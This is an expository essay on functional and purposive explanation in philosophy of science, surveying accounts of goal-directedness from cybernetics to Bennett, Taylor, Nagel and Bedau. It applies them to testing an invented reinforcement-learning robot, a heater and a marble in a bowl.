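# Functional and purposive explanation: how each can be tested, and what this means for explaining artificial agents

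## Three ways to explain what a system does

Teleology, from the Greek *telos* (end), is the study of functions, goals and purposes. Teleological explanations are common in everyday talk and in science: the heart beats to move the blood, and a thermostat switches the boiler on to keep the room warm. The philosopher Matthew Tugby (2024) points out in *Teleology* that such explanations all relate a means to an end. But they do not all make the same claim. A biologist who assigns a function to an enzyme is not calling it a purposeful agent. Philosophers have long disagreed about what these explanations mean and whether any evidence could show one of them to be true.

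### A robot and its charger

An invented example helps distinguish the different claims. A robot stands on a row of nine cells, numbered 1 to 9 from left to right. It starts every training run at cell 5 and moves one cell at a time. Its charger is always at cell 9, always with a lamp hanging over it. In the first runs the robot wanders left and right at random. After a few hundred runs it takes four steps to the right and charges.

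The robot is a *learning agent*, an artificial system whose way of choosing actions comes from training instead of hand-written rules. Its *policy* is the rule, possibly a random one, by which it picks an action in each situation. Before training, the policy at cell 5 might be to go left or right with probability 0.5 each; afterwards it might be to go right with probability 0.99 (these numbers are invented too). Training changes these probabilities using *reward*, a number that determines which ways of acting are strengthened or weakened. The designers could set the reward at 1 for a run that ends at the charger and at 0 for any other run, and training would then make the steps of a successful run more probable next time. This is reinforcement learning, the subject of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The robot learns from the results of its own attempts,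 without correct moves to copy. Reward is defined by its role in training, which leaves open whether the trained robot pursues reward, or pursues anything.

One way to explain why the robot goes right is that the habit is there because it got the robot charged. This is a functional explanation, and it concerns how the habit arose. It relies on a *functional law*, a general statement that a part, trait or habit is present in systems of some kind because of an effect it has there. Going right also brought the robot into the lamplight and wore down its wheels, but these effects are not the habit's function because they did not strengthen it.

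Another answer is that the robot goes right because that is required for reaching the charger. This purposive explanation rests on the *purposive law* that the robot does whatever is required, in its situation, to reach the charger. The law also applies to situations that did not occur in training. For example, if the charger were at cell 1, the law would imply that the robot goes left.

In *Cognitive ethology*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1983) stated purposive laws in a simple form taken from earlier work by Charles Taylor. Suppose an animal's situation and build are such that if it does A, it will soon reach G. Under a purposive law with G as the goal, an animal in that position does A, whatever action A is, provided A is within its physical powers. Bennett admitted that no real animal obeys such a law. He could decide to give an animal G if and only if it lay down and stood up three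 times in quick succession, and the animal would go without because it had no way to find out about the arrangement. He therefore added the condition that the animal *has the information* that A would bring G. The same condition applies to the robot, so moving its charger out of range of its sensors does not test the law.

Both answers have rivals that mention no goal at all. The robot goes towards the lamp. Or, simpler still, it always goes right. These are *dependence laws*, which give behaviour as a function of stimulus and internal state. ("It always goes right" is the limiting case, where neither makes any difference.)

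Finally, one can describe the whole robot as a *goal-directed system*, meaning one that reaches or keeps a certain state across a range of disturbances by compensating for them. If it is pushed back two cells, it makes up the lost ground. A robot that always goes right would do that too, so whether a robot counts as goal-directed depends largely on which disturbances the range includes.

Once the habit has formed, all of these statements fit what the robot does in training, because the lamp and the charger are always together at the right-hand end of the row. Unlike the others, the functional explanation could be true of a robot that heads for lamps, one that only ever goes right, or one that would find its charger anywhere, because it explains why the robot has the habit without specifying exactly what the habit is.

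Bennett worked through a similar case. An animal seems to have the goal of escaping from leopards: whenever there are signs of a leopard, it does something that gets it away. Suppose that on every such occasion there was also a certain smell, which a chemist could define without mentioning leopards, and that the animal always responded with the same muscular movement. The law "When it meets this smell, it makes this movement" would then cover the same events. Bennett would prefer this lower-level law to the one about leopards because its concepts are more basic and apply more widely. To test whether the two laws cover the same events, an observer has to look at occasions when there are signs of a leopard other than the smell, or when escape takes a different movement.

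Bennett's preference for mechanical laws is a rule for choosing between laws that explain equally well, not evidence that the animal has no goal. He also did not think that explaining each event mechanically was enough to rule out the purposive law, which is still warranted as long as it unites a class of events that no single mechanical law covers.

This matters for learning agents because every such agent has a policy, and a policy written out in full is itself a dependence law. Suppose the charger could be in any cell. With nine cells for the robot and eight others for the charger, there are 72 situations, and a list of 72 moves would match a charger-seeking robot exactly. The purposive law covers the whole list in one sentence. On a bare row, so does "it moves towards the charger", which is only the lamp law with a different object in it. The two laws imply different moves when the way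 to the charger first leads away from it. Psychologists' stock illustration of this difference comes from William James, whom Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld quote at length in *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*. Iron filings press against whatever lies between them and the magnet, while Romeo climbs the wall between himself and Juliet. Suppose, similarly, that a door at cell 7 blocks the robot's way and opens only after a visit to cell 3. A robot that obeys the purposive law and has this information goes left first, while a robot that merely moves towards the charger ends up pushing at the door.

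### Two senses of "functional"

The word "functional" has two meanings in this literature, one biological and one mathematical. Krohs (2023), in *Function*, finds nothing in common between them except the history of the word. He traces the biological meaning to the medieval Latin *functio*, the exercise of a public office. A function in this sense is a role in a larger whole. A weak heart still has the function of pumping blood, just as an official who does the job badly still holds the office, so this meaning includes the idea of malfunction. A function in mathematics assigns to each element of one set exactly one element of another.

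In *Why Organisms Behave*, a chapter of *Science and Human Behavior*, the behaviourist B. F. Skinner (1953) used "functional" in its mathematical sense. He proposed replacing "cause-and-effect connection" with "functional relation", by which he meant only that a change in one variable goes with a change in another. In his example, someone is more likely to drink a glass of water if she has gone without water, if the room is hot, or if there was salt in her food. The explanation doesn't refer to what drinking is for. Philosophers of physics also use "functional laws" to mean equations that relate one quantity to another.

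So "it goes towards the lamp" is a functional law in Skinner's sense, and "the habit is there because it got the robot charged" is a functional explanation in the biologist's sense. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other. From here on, "functional" refers only to serving an end, and "dependence law" refers to a law of Skinner's kind.

Even those who use the word in the biological sense disagree about what a functional explanation explains. Manning (1998), in *Functional explanation*, distinguishes two views. On the first, it explains how a larger system achieves something, for example how the robot's light sensor helps it reach the charger. On the second, it explains causally why the item with the function exists. The definition of a functional law above follows the second view and is close to Larry Wright's 1973 formula. In Krohs's rendering, X has the function Z if X is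 there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. The two views require different evidence. An engineer can find out what a sensor contributes by testing it, but to learn why a habit is present she needs to know something about the training.

### How a goal can explain what comes before it

Aristotle held that to understand a kidney, one must know what it is for. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation*, such purposes came to look obscure and hard to reconcile with the rest of science after the scientific revolution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) lists the standing complaints: goals seem to require a special life force or a mind where there is none, they seem untestable, and they seem to require causes that work backwards in time.

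The last complaint is the best known. The philosopher Justin Garson illustrates it with the kidney. A kidney has to be in the body before it can filter blood, so how can the filtering explain why the kidney is there? Similarly, the robot arrives at cell 9 after its fourth step, so the arrival can hardly have caused the first step.

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, observed that people often fail to reach their goals, and that an event that never happens cannot have moved them to act. A person acts because she wants a certain result and believes the action will bring it about, and she has both the desire and the belief before she acts. In an example from Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld, a professor gives a surprise quiz to teach her students a lesson. She already wishes to teach the lesson when she gives the quiz, even though the lesson itself comes later. This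 account applies to a robot only if the robot has internal states that function as a desire and a belief, and the robot on the row may have neither.

An explanation can also rest on a present disposition. Tugby's example is a knife, which can have the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything. Statements about functions are at least partly about what a thing can do now. Likewise, the robot at cell 5 may already be disposed to go to the charger wherever the charger is. It would have that disposition at cell 5 even if the power later failed at cell 7.

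Skinner proposed explaining what someone does by the consequences that have followed similar behaviour before, not by the consequences that will follow. A spider, for example, spins its web because earlier spiders caught food with theirs. This is exactly right for the functional explanation of the robot's habit, because earlier arrivals at the charger produced the later habit, so the cause came before the effect, as usual.

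It is much more doubtful that explaining behaviour by its past consequences also disposes of purposes. Skinner thought it did. He argued that when we say a man walking down the street means to post a letter, we only point to one of the variables that control his walking. Krohs reports that biologists found such a complete ban on purposive language unconvincing and gave it up. The weak point is probably the word "similar". A robot that turned left the first time it detected a charger at cell 1 would be doing something that had never earned it a reward. To explain the turn by past consequences, Skinner would have to count it as similar to the robot's earlier moves to the right, and the obvious similarity is that they all lead to the charger.

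An explanation can get the time order right and still be false, or even untestable. Hempel and Oppenheim warned that it is very easy to supply motives after the event. In an example they borrowed from the sociologist Edgar Zilsel, we feel we understand why a town's morale collapses under heavy bombing, but we would feel we understood just as well if the town turned defiant. Skinner had a related complaint about saying that a man eats because he is hungry. If the eating is our only evidence of the hunger, we have described one fact twice. "It goes to the charger because it wants to charge" can be empty in the same way.

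### Testing, confirming and refuting

Hempel (1945), in *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (I.)*, calls a statement testable in principle if one can describe the findings that would count for or against it, even if nobody can collect them yet. The claim that the robot always goes right is testable in this sense, but the claim that it goes where its inner striving leads is not, until someone explains how to find out where the striving leads other than by watching where the robot goes.

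Evidence *verifies* a statement if it conclusively shows that the statement is true, and *refutes* it if it conclusively shows that the statement is false. Evidence *confirms* a statement if it agrees with the statement and supports it, though the statement may still be false. Evidence *disconfirms* a statement if it counts against the statement without refuting it.

Hempel started from a rule for laws of the form "all A are B", which he took from the philosopher Jean Nicod. An A that is B confirms the law, an A that is not B disconfirms it, and anything that is not an A is irrelevant. Suppose the law is that whenever the lamp is lit, the robot moves towards it. A run in which the lamp is lit and the robot moves towards it confirms the law, a run in which the lamp is lit and the robot moves away disconfirms it, and a run with the lamp off is irrelevant. Hempel rejected the rule as a full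 definition of confirmation because it makes confirmation depend on wording. "All ravens are black" means the same as "whatever is not black is not a raven", yet by Nicod's rule a black raven confirms only the first sentence and a green leaf only the second. He kept the part that matters most in practice, that an A which is B confirms the law.

By that standard, every run in which the trained robot takes its four steps to the right confirms that it always goes right, that it goes towards the lamp, and that it does whatever is required to reach the charger. Another thousand such runs would give no reason to prefer one of these explanations to the others. To distinguish between them, someone has to move the lamp or the charger.

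No amount of evidence can conclusively verify a general law because, as Hempel explains, the law covers an unlimited number of possible cases, many of them in the future or in an unrecoverable past. A single contrary case can refute the law, provided that the case was described correctly. Bennett's condition about information makes this hard to establish for purposive laws. If the robot rolls away from the charger, a defender of the law can reply that it had not detected the charger, but this reply is useful only if there is a separate way to check what the robot had detected.

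By contrast, a single specimen verifies a statement that something exists, but no finite search can conclusively refute it. "The robot has some goal or other" means that there is some state G such that the robot always does whatever is required for G. Observation cannot verify this claim, because it contains a law, and cannot refute it, because after each failure there is another G to try. Hempel noted that Nicod's rule gives no guidance for such mixed statements. "The robot's goal is to reach the charger" is riskier, because a few well-chosen runs could count heavily against it.

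## Testing whether a system is goal-directed

No failed test can refute the claim that a system has some goal or other, so the tester first has to specify a goal state, with a margin of error and a time limit. She also lists the disturbances the system is supposed to compensate for. She then varies them one at a time, holding the others fixed, and records how much each can vary before the system stops reaching or keeping the goal state.

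Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, counts a change in the surroundings as a disturbance only if it would prevent the outcome unless the system compensated. The tester therefore needs a comparison run with the compensating part switched off. For example, a room stays at the same temperature after someone repaints the door, with or without a thermostat, so the steady temperature is not evidence of regulation.

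The same procedure works on animals. Freshwater plankton move up and down in the water each day. The philosopher Larry Wright held that experiments with artificial light could show that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around them roughly constant. He thought its function was to maintain a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, thinks the function is more likely to be avoiding predators. The light experiments can't settle that disagreement, because they test what state the plankton maintain, not how the movement benefits them.

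### A heater and its range

The numbers in this example are invented. An unheated room settles at the outside temperature. A heater can make the room up to 20 degrees warmer than outside, and a thermostat sets how much warmer. The goal state is a room temperature of 20°C.

The room settles at the outside temperature plus the number of degrees the heater adds. To keep the room at 20°C, the heater must add the difference between 20°C and the outside temperature. It can add only 0 to 20 degrees, so the description "it keeps the room at 20°C" is true when the outside temperature is between 0°C and 20°C and false otherwise.

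| Outside (°C) | Degrees needed | Degrees added | Room (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 15 | 15 | 20 |
| 12 | 8 | 8 | 20 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 26 | −6 | 0 | 26 |

For the comparison run, the tester disconnects the thermostat and leaves the heater at a fixed output that keeps the room 10 degrees warmer than outside. The room is then at 20 degrees only when the outside temperature is 10.

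The description fails at −5 because the heater is running at full power and the room is still 5 degrees short. It fails at 26 because the heater is off and cannot cool the room. As long as O is between 0 and 20, "it keeps the room at 20" and "it keeps the room from falling below 20" imply the same readings, but only the second is true at 26. The tester should probably restate the goal, not just report a shorter range.

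Varying one thing at a time can also mislead. Suppose an open window halves the heater's effect, so that the room settles at O + H/2. The tester starts on a 12-degree day with the window shut. When the outside temperature drops to 5, the room stays at 20. Back at 12 degrees, she opens the window and the room still stays at 20, with the heater now running at 16 to add 8 degrees. But if she opens the window on the 5-degree day, the room falls to 15. With the window open, the heater can hold the room at 20 only when the outside temperature is between 10 and 20, which she would not have found out without combining the two disturbances.

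Finally, suppose a fault makes the thermometer read 3 degrees too high. The heater now holds the room at 17 degrees for every outside temperature from −3 to 17. By the test, it is a good regulator with the goal of 17 degrees. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, regards this as a defect of all tests of this kind, since they assign the wrong goal to a malfunctioning system. To call 17 a fault, one has to know what the heater is for, which can't be learned from the room's temperatures.

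### Negative feedback

The best-known early criterion treats purposeful behaviour as the work of systems that reduce the gap between the current state of affairs and an intended one. It came out of the Second World War, when Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow were trying to build a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. According to Pickering in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed but led Wiener to this view of purpose.

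*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) classifies behaviour, which it defines as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it, and passive otherwise, like the flight of a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and random if not. The paper defines a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event.

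They called purposeful behaviour teleological if signals from the goal correct it along the way. Teleological behaviour is predictive if the object heads for where its goal will be. A cat chasing a mouse predicts in this way, but an amoeba only follows the source it reacts to. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. On this scheme, the heater's behaviour is active, purposeful and teleological, but not predictive. It would also be predictive if the heater started up in response to a weather forecast.

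Rosenblueth and colleagues argued that not all machines are purposeful. Engineers design a roulette wheel so that it has no purpose. A clock is designed for a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but it does not move towards a final condition. A gun can be used for a purpose, but it can also be fired at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful because reaching a goal is part of how it works.

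The difference is *negative feedback*, in which the object's distance from its goal at each moment controls what it does next. (In positive feedback, part of the output returns and adds to the input without correcting it.) Moving the goal after the behaviour has started tests for negative feedback. If the target turns, the torpedo turns too, while a shell already in the air stays on its path. A snake's strike at a frog is like the shell, because it is probably too quick for a signal from the eye to reach the muscles in time to change it.

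The snake example shows that the classification is not quite consistent. Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, and then described a class of purposeful behaviour without feedback. They reduced the conflict by requiring signals from the goal only "at some time", and the snake did see the frog before it struck. But the same class includes a machine that cannot detect light and that someone has set to hit a lamp, where the only signals from the lamp went to the person who aimed the machine.

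Missing the goal doesn't show that a system lacks negative feedback. A light-seeking machine may overshoot when its target moves. The light then turns it back more strongly, so it overshoots again, and the swings may grow until it misses altogether. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand shakes more and more widely as they lift a glass of water to their lips. Unlike a random miss, growing swings around a target are evidence that the target is controlling the movement.

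According to Okasha, the biologist Ernst Mayr held that a process is goal-directed because an evolved program starts and guides it. Mayr granted that feedback often helps a process reach its endpoint despite perturbations, but thought it only improves precision. Ernest Nagel, the philosopher who did most to develop the opposing view, objected that nobody can observe the program, so we must be judging goals by something else. Okasha rightly replies that how we recognise a goal-directed process and what makes it one are different questions. But a tester who can observe only behaviour still cannot use the program to judge whether a system is goal-directed.

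### Does everything have a purpose?

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor argued that the 1943 definitions cover too much. He noted that, under the definition of behaviour, a perfectly still object "behaves" whenever things around it move. He also noted that Rosenblueth and colleagues never defined "correlation", and that in the ordinary sense two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation. On that reading, the definition of purposeful behaviour excludes very little. It covers a lorry that loses its brakes and ends up in a pond, because the lorry is active until its engine dies and reaches a final condition with a definite spatial relation to the pond.

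Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) replied to Taylor in the same year, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They maintained that purpose should be judged by what an object does, regardless of what it is made of or what its maker intended. Their example, quoted as an epigraph in *The Engineering of Purpose*, is a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls steered it instead of a driver. According to Tugby, they also pointed out that a weapon may be organised so as to kill innocent people, contrary to its designer's intentions.

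This answers the suspicion that a machine's purpose is just its maker's purpose, but it doesn't by itself answer the charge that the definition covers nearly everything. The example of the car suggests a better answer to that charge. If the man crosses the road, the car crosses too, whereas if someone had moved the pond fifty metres to the left, the lorry would have ended up in a field. So the objection succeeds against a definition that mentions only the final condition, but not one that also requires the behaviour to change when the goal moves.

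### Learning the range from observation

R. B. Braithwaite's 1953 account centres on the range of conditions under which a system can reach its goal. According to Salmon's *The First Decade (1948-57)*, Braithwaite noticed two striking features of goal-directed behaviour. *Plasticity* is the ability to reach the goal in more than one way, as when a rat finds its usual route through a maze blocked and tries another. *Variancy* is the variety of circumstances in which the system can reach the goal. For example, a homing torpedo can, within limits, hit its target however the target tries to evade it and whatever the state of the sea.

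A system's initial state and its surrounding conditions together determine a chain of events. For a given initial state, the system's variancy consists of every set of conditions for which that chain ends in the goal. With the window shut, the heater's variancy is every outside temperature from 0 to 20. When the heater is stuck at 10 degrees, its variancy has only one member, so it has effectively no plasticity.

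Anyone who knows the heater's power can deduce its range, as above, and would learn nothing new from being told that the heater runs *in order to* keep the room at 20. Braithwaite thought that goal explanations of torpedoes and thermostats were merely shorthand for longer causal explanations, and not very interesting philosophically.

By contrast, nobody can deduce from physics and chemistry which mazes the rat will solve. But an observer can watch it reach the food from the north and south entrances, and again after she blocks the left-hand alley. If she concludes that its goal is to reach the food, she can predict that it will also get there when she blocks the right-hand alley instead. No mechanism she knows of implies this, so the goal description is informative. It is also testable, because the prediction would fail if the rat sat down in front of the barrier.

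Whether a goal description is informative in this way depends on the observer's knowledge as well as the system. Someone given the heater in a sealed box would have to learn its range by trial, as with the rat. Braithwaite did not think the rat's behaviour was beyond causal explanation in principle. Nagel went further and argued that in many physiological cases the causal explanation is already available and could replace talk of goals.

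### Goals that are never reached

We can learn a range by trial only if some trials succeed. The philosopher Israel Scheffler asked how an account like Braithwaite's could explain behaviour whose goal is missing. In his example, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole, but no mouse comes out. No chain of events ends in a caught mouse, so there is no success to include in the variancy. If we drop the requirement of success, we face what Scheffler called the difficulty of multiple goals, because the crouching fits the goal of catching a bird just as well as the goal of catching a mouse.

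Scheffler also argued that we can't identify the cat's goal just from what it would do. If a mouse had come out, the cat would have chased it, and this is true even if no mouse ever comes. But the cat would also have gone after a bowl of cream if one had appeared, even though it was not crouching there for cream.

Tugby collects further objections to the reply. Suppose that whenever a mouse appeared, the cat's owner would put down some salmon, which the cat likes better. The cat would then not catch the mouse, although catching a mouse is what it was crouching for. We could deal with this case by requiring the cat's relevant psychological and physical properties to stay the same in the imagined situation. But that doesn't help with a bird of prey that always wounds its victims and never kills them, perhaps because odd shadows confuse it. Nothing inside the bird has to change, and everything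 it does and would do suggests that its goal is to wound, when its real goal is to kill. We could add that the animal would succeed if there were no obstacles. However, nobody can list every possible obstacle, and if an obstacle is just anything that prevents success, it is trivially true that the animal would succeed without any.

Tugby concludes that it may be better to treat goal-directedness as a real property of a system, and the facts about what the system would do as symptoms of that property. Whether or not he is right, the cases are a bigger problem for definitions than for tests, because a tester doesn't need a formula that covers every possible interference. She can test salmon as a disturbance, find that it ends the hunt, and report that the cat pursues mice across a range of disturbances that does not include salmon. To deal with the cream, she can look at what starts the behaviour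 as well as what would end it. If the cat crouches at holes that smell of mice and ignores those that don't, this is evidence that its goal is the mouse. For the bird, she could remove the shadows and see whether it begins to kill. These results don't prove what the goal is, but each makes some candidates less likely.

### The marble in the bowl

A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, and if someone pushes it away, it rolls back. A pendulum also returns to rest each time the wind disturbs it. Both reach the same state from different starting points and after disturbances, but hardly anyone would say that they have goals. Bedau calls the search for a condition that excludes such cases the equilibrium problem.

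The 1943 classification offers one possible way to distinguish the marble from the heater, because Rosenblueth and colleagues applied the word "purposeful" only to active behaviour. The marble is passive because the push that moves it up the side also supplies the energy for its return, whereas the heater burns fuel. However, they also classed a bird's soaring flight as passive, because it uses energy from the air, even though the bird may well be flying to a particular place.

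Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), looked instead at how a response comes to fit its circumstances. A response and a circumstance that occur together are *directively correlated* with respect to a later outcome if some earlier variable affects both, and if, over a range of values of that variable, each response would produce the outcome in its own circumstance but not in another. For the heater, the earlier variable is the weather. At 5 degrees outside the heater adds 15, and at 12 degrees it adds 8. If we exchange the two responses, the room settles at 13 degrees in the first case and at 27 in the second. A tester can make this exchange by recording the heater's output on one day and replaying it on another. If the room still stays at 20, the heater's responses were not what kept it there.

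Nagel described a system by its *state variables*, the quantities whose values together determine whether it is in the goal state. A change in one of them would take the system out of that state unless the others changed to compensate. His main example is the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. If the animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys adjust how fast they remove water, and its muscles adjust how fast they release it.

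To exclude the marble, Nagel added Sommerhoff's requirement that, within certain limits, any value of one variable must be compatible with any values of the others at the same moment. The marble fails this requirement because, in a given bowl, its distance from the bottom fixes the force that pulls it back. A Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce its steam supply, meets the requirement. Speed and spread vary together while the governor is connected to the engine, but any speed is compatible with any spread once it is disconnected. The way the parts are put together, and not a law of nature alone, ties the two variables to each other.

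Bedau found counterexamples to several readings of this requirement. If a system only needs to be governed by two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because its length varies with air temperature. If the system needs two independent *restoring* forces, a steel pendulum above a magnet qualifies. Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated would exclude the magnet, but it would also exclude the regulation of water in the blood, since the kidneys and muscles each respond only to the water level and not to each other. Requiring the disturbing forces to be independent of the restoring forces would exclude the genuine cases, because a regulator keeps the two in balance.

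Nagel therefore made an exception for any balance that the system itself brings about. Bedau replied that the marble's balance also depends on structure, since smashing the bowl destroys it. This is perhaps the weakest of his counterexamples. Someone can disconnect a governor from its engine and leave both in working order, but the marble and bowl have no such connection to remove, so one has to break the bowl itself. A defender of Nagel could use this difference as the test, but would then have to say what counts as a connection and what counts as a part, which is easier for a steam engine than for a cell.

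Another proposal is that the causal path from disturbance to response must not be too simple or direct. Bedau responds with a steel pendulum hung by a rubber band from a balloon, above an electromagnet. The whole thing hangs from a second pendulum, and the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge controls the temperature. The causal path is very indirect, but the system still has no goal.

### Value as the missing element

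Bedau concluded that the marble is not goal-directed because its behavior lacks value, not because it is too simple. A woodpecker's search for grubs is good for the woodpecker, and a governor is good for the people who use the engine, but a marble's return to the bottom of a bowl need not be good for anything. To support this, he imagined a creature whose organ of balance is a marble in a bowl. The marble moves as before, but now it has a function and belongs to a goal-directed system. The same is true if people use a marble in a bowl to check whether a surface is stable.

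Bedau meant more by "good for" than "helps to keep going". A steady flow of water sustains the whirlpool in a draining bath, but it isn't good for the whirlpool, because a whirlpool has no interests. Water is good for a plant, which can be better or worse off regardless of what anyone thinks of it. Bedau proposed value only as a necessary condition for goal-directedness, and he allowed that the condition may be met if a suitable person believes or intends that the system is of value. The heater in an empty house can therefore still have a goal, because whoever installed it expected to benefit.

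Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, makes a related objection to the tradition that began with the 1943 paper. He argues that a goal has to originate in an agent whose goal it is, and that machines get theirs from the people who make and use them. On his view, an account that starts from torpedoes mistakenly uses derived goals to explain the original goals they depend on.

If Bedau is right, disturbing a system and measuring its response is not enough to show that it is goal-directed. The marble in the organ and the marble on the table respond to every disturbance in the same way, so the tester also has to find out whether anything benefits. Evidence of benefit is a different kind of evidence and is harder to agree on. Nagel and Bedau would disagree about whether a thermostat is goal-directed if it formed by accident and regulates a cave where nothing lives, and no experiment on it would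 settle the disagreement.

Both of them assumed that the marble has no goal and looked for a condition that would exclude it. Nagel insisted on excluding it because, if nearly every process counts as goal-directed, the label no longer distinguishes anything. Okasha observes that participants in the debate normally assumed that they already knew which systems are goal-directed, and that these systems form a natural kind. He doubts that they were entitled to assume this, partly because biologists seldom use the term "goal-directed" and do not use it as a technical term.

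A claim that a system is goal-directed is easier to test if it specifies the range of disturbances the system can overcome. A marble in a bowl returns to the bottom after a push, but if someone tilts the bowl it comes to rest in a different place, and if there is a pebble at the bottom it stops against the pebble. A woodpecker that finds no grubs in one tree can fly to another. An observer can record these responses and compare the two ranges, or even measure them, as more recent work does, without first deciding whether the marble has a goal.

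## Testing a purposive law

A purposive law implies a particular act in each situation, so an observer can check it one act at a time. If she knows only which disturbances a system can overcome, she can predict where it will succeed but not what it will do.

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor (not Richard Taylor) gave the best-known form of purposive law in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), which attacks behaviourist psychology. Under this law, a behaviour B occurs whenever the state of a system and its surroundings is such that the goal G requires B.

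Taylor argued that a purposive law can be tested because an observer can establish that the goal G requires the behavior B before B happens, without using B as evidence. If "the goal requires a left turn" meant only that the system turns left, the law would describe one fact twice, as when we explain eating by a hunger that we infer from the eating. In the example of the robot on a row of nine cells, someone who has a plan of the row but has never seen the robot move can work out that a robot at cell 5 has to go left to reach a charger at cell 1. If the plan is too complicated, she can push the robot by hand along each route and note which ones end at the charger. Whether the robot goes left on its own is a separate fact, which she can check by letting go of it.

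"Requires" is a strong relation, though. If there is one charger at cell 1 and another at cell 9, the robot can reach a charger by turning left or right. Neither turn is required, so the law implies only that the robot will make one or the other. Larry Wright, who built his account of goal-directed behaviour on Taylor's, used a weaker relation. On his account, a system does B for the sake of G if B tends to bring about G and B occurs *because* it tends to bring about G. His formula for functions contains the same "because". With two chargers, the robot can therefore turn either way for the sake of charging.

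The "because" is the harder condition to check. Going right also tended to wear down the robot's wheels, but nobody thinks it went right for that reason. The tester has to change whether B leads to G and keep everything else the same. Suppose the door at cell 7 opens only after a visit to cell 3, and the robot has learned to go left first. The tester then props the door open where the robot can see it. If the robot was visiting cell 3 because the visit got it to the charger, it should soon drop the detour. If it still visits cell 3 after fifty runs, the visit is a routine. Past reinforcement could also make the robot drop the detour, so this test does not rule out every rival explanation. *Explanation, Teleology, and Operant Behaviorism* finds limited support in Taylor's analysis for Skinner's claim that behaviour shaped by its results is the real field of purpose.

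Lowell Nissen, in *Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior*, objected that Wright's account cannot handle behaviour directed at impossible goals. This seems right. If someone has taken the charger away, nothing the robot does tends to bring it to the charger, yet it may search the whole row. Similarly, a person may spend years trying to square the circle, though nothing they do tends to achieve it.

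Jonathan Bennett's law comes closer to handling such cases because it makes what the animal does depend on its information about which act would bring it G. Bennett used "registration" to mean having a fact about one's situation available to act on, and he treated belief as one species of it. A search for a missing charger requires belief, since there is no fact to register, though he admitted that he had probably not drawn the line between the two correctly. The law's main advantage over Taylor's version is that the act is a variable, so the same law applies when an animal whose goal is to eat kills because killing brings food and when it climbs because climbing does.

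### Setting up the test

The tester first writes down the goal with its deadline, which is that the robot is at the charger within twenty moves. Then she lists the rival laws and looks for arrangements in which the goal requires different acts. She records the first move that each law implies for each arrangement before she lets the robot go. In this invented example, every run starts at cell 5, and the robot knows how the door works.

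| Arrangement | Always goes right | Goes towards the lamp | Goes towards the charger | Does whatever gets it to the charger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charger and lamp at 9 | right | right | right | right |
| Charger and lamp at 1 | right | left | left | left |
| Charger at 1, lamp at 9 | right | right | left | left |
| Charger and lamp at 9, door at 7 shut until a visit to 3 | right | right | right | left |

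The first row is the training arrangement, and it supports every law equally. In the last row, only the purposive law implies a left turn, but one left turn would not be enough to confirm that law, because a robot that avoids shut doors would also turn left. So the tester moves the door's switch from cell 3 to cell 6 and lets the robot learn its new position. Reaching the goal now requires moving right first, while a robot that avoids shut doors still goes left.

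She also has to allow for luck. A robot that picks its first move by tossing a coin will get any one arrangement right half the time, but it will get ten in a row right only once in 1,024 attempts. A robot that makes the required first move with probability 0.99 will still make at least one wrong first move in about 10% of ten-trial series. If the law is probabilistic, a single wrong move does not refute it, and the tester should decide beforehand how many wrong moves would.

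Bennett proposed the same kind of test for his leopard-avoiding animal. The observer can count the animal's first response to a new situation or give it some trials to learn from. He did not think she had to set up the situations herself, because she tests the same hypothesis if she waits for them to arise.

Someone testing a purposive law should ascribe a goal no more specific than her tests can distinguish. Bennett's example, in a reply to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is a monkey, Tom, whose call sends another monkey, Sam, into the trees. Tom may want Sam to believe that there is a leopard, or may only want Sam in the trees. Tom's behaviour cannot show which if the trees are always the right place to go when a leopard is near. Suppose instead that the right place varies, and that Tom gets Sam to do various things that have nothing in common except that they suit the presence of a leopard.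 Even then, Bennett pointed out, Tom may only want Sam to do something suitable, and have no interest in what Sam believes.

### Excusing a failed prediction

Every prediction in the table depends on assumptions as well as the purposive law. The tester assumes that the robot is currently trying to reach the charger, has the relevant information, can make the move, and has no other goal that interferes. If the robot goes right when the prediction was left, the law or at least one of these assumptions is false, but the result alone doesn't show which. Someone who wants to keep the law can therefore always reject an assumption instead.

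Such excuses are often true. But an excuse also changes what the law implies about other cases, which gives us one way to check the excuse. Suppose the charger and lamp are at cell 1 and the robot goes right. A defender of the law says that the robot's sensor reaches only three cells, so it had not detected a charger four cells away. But in training the charger was at cell 9, also four cells from the start. If the excuse is true, the robot had not detected the charger when it set off in training either, and the law no longer explains the training successes that suggested it.

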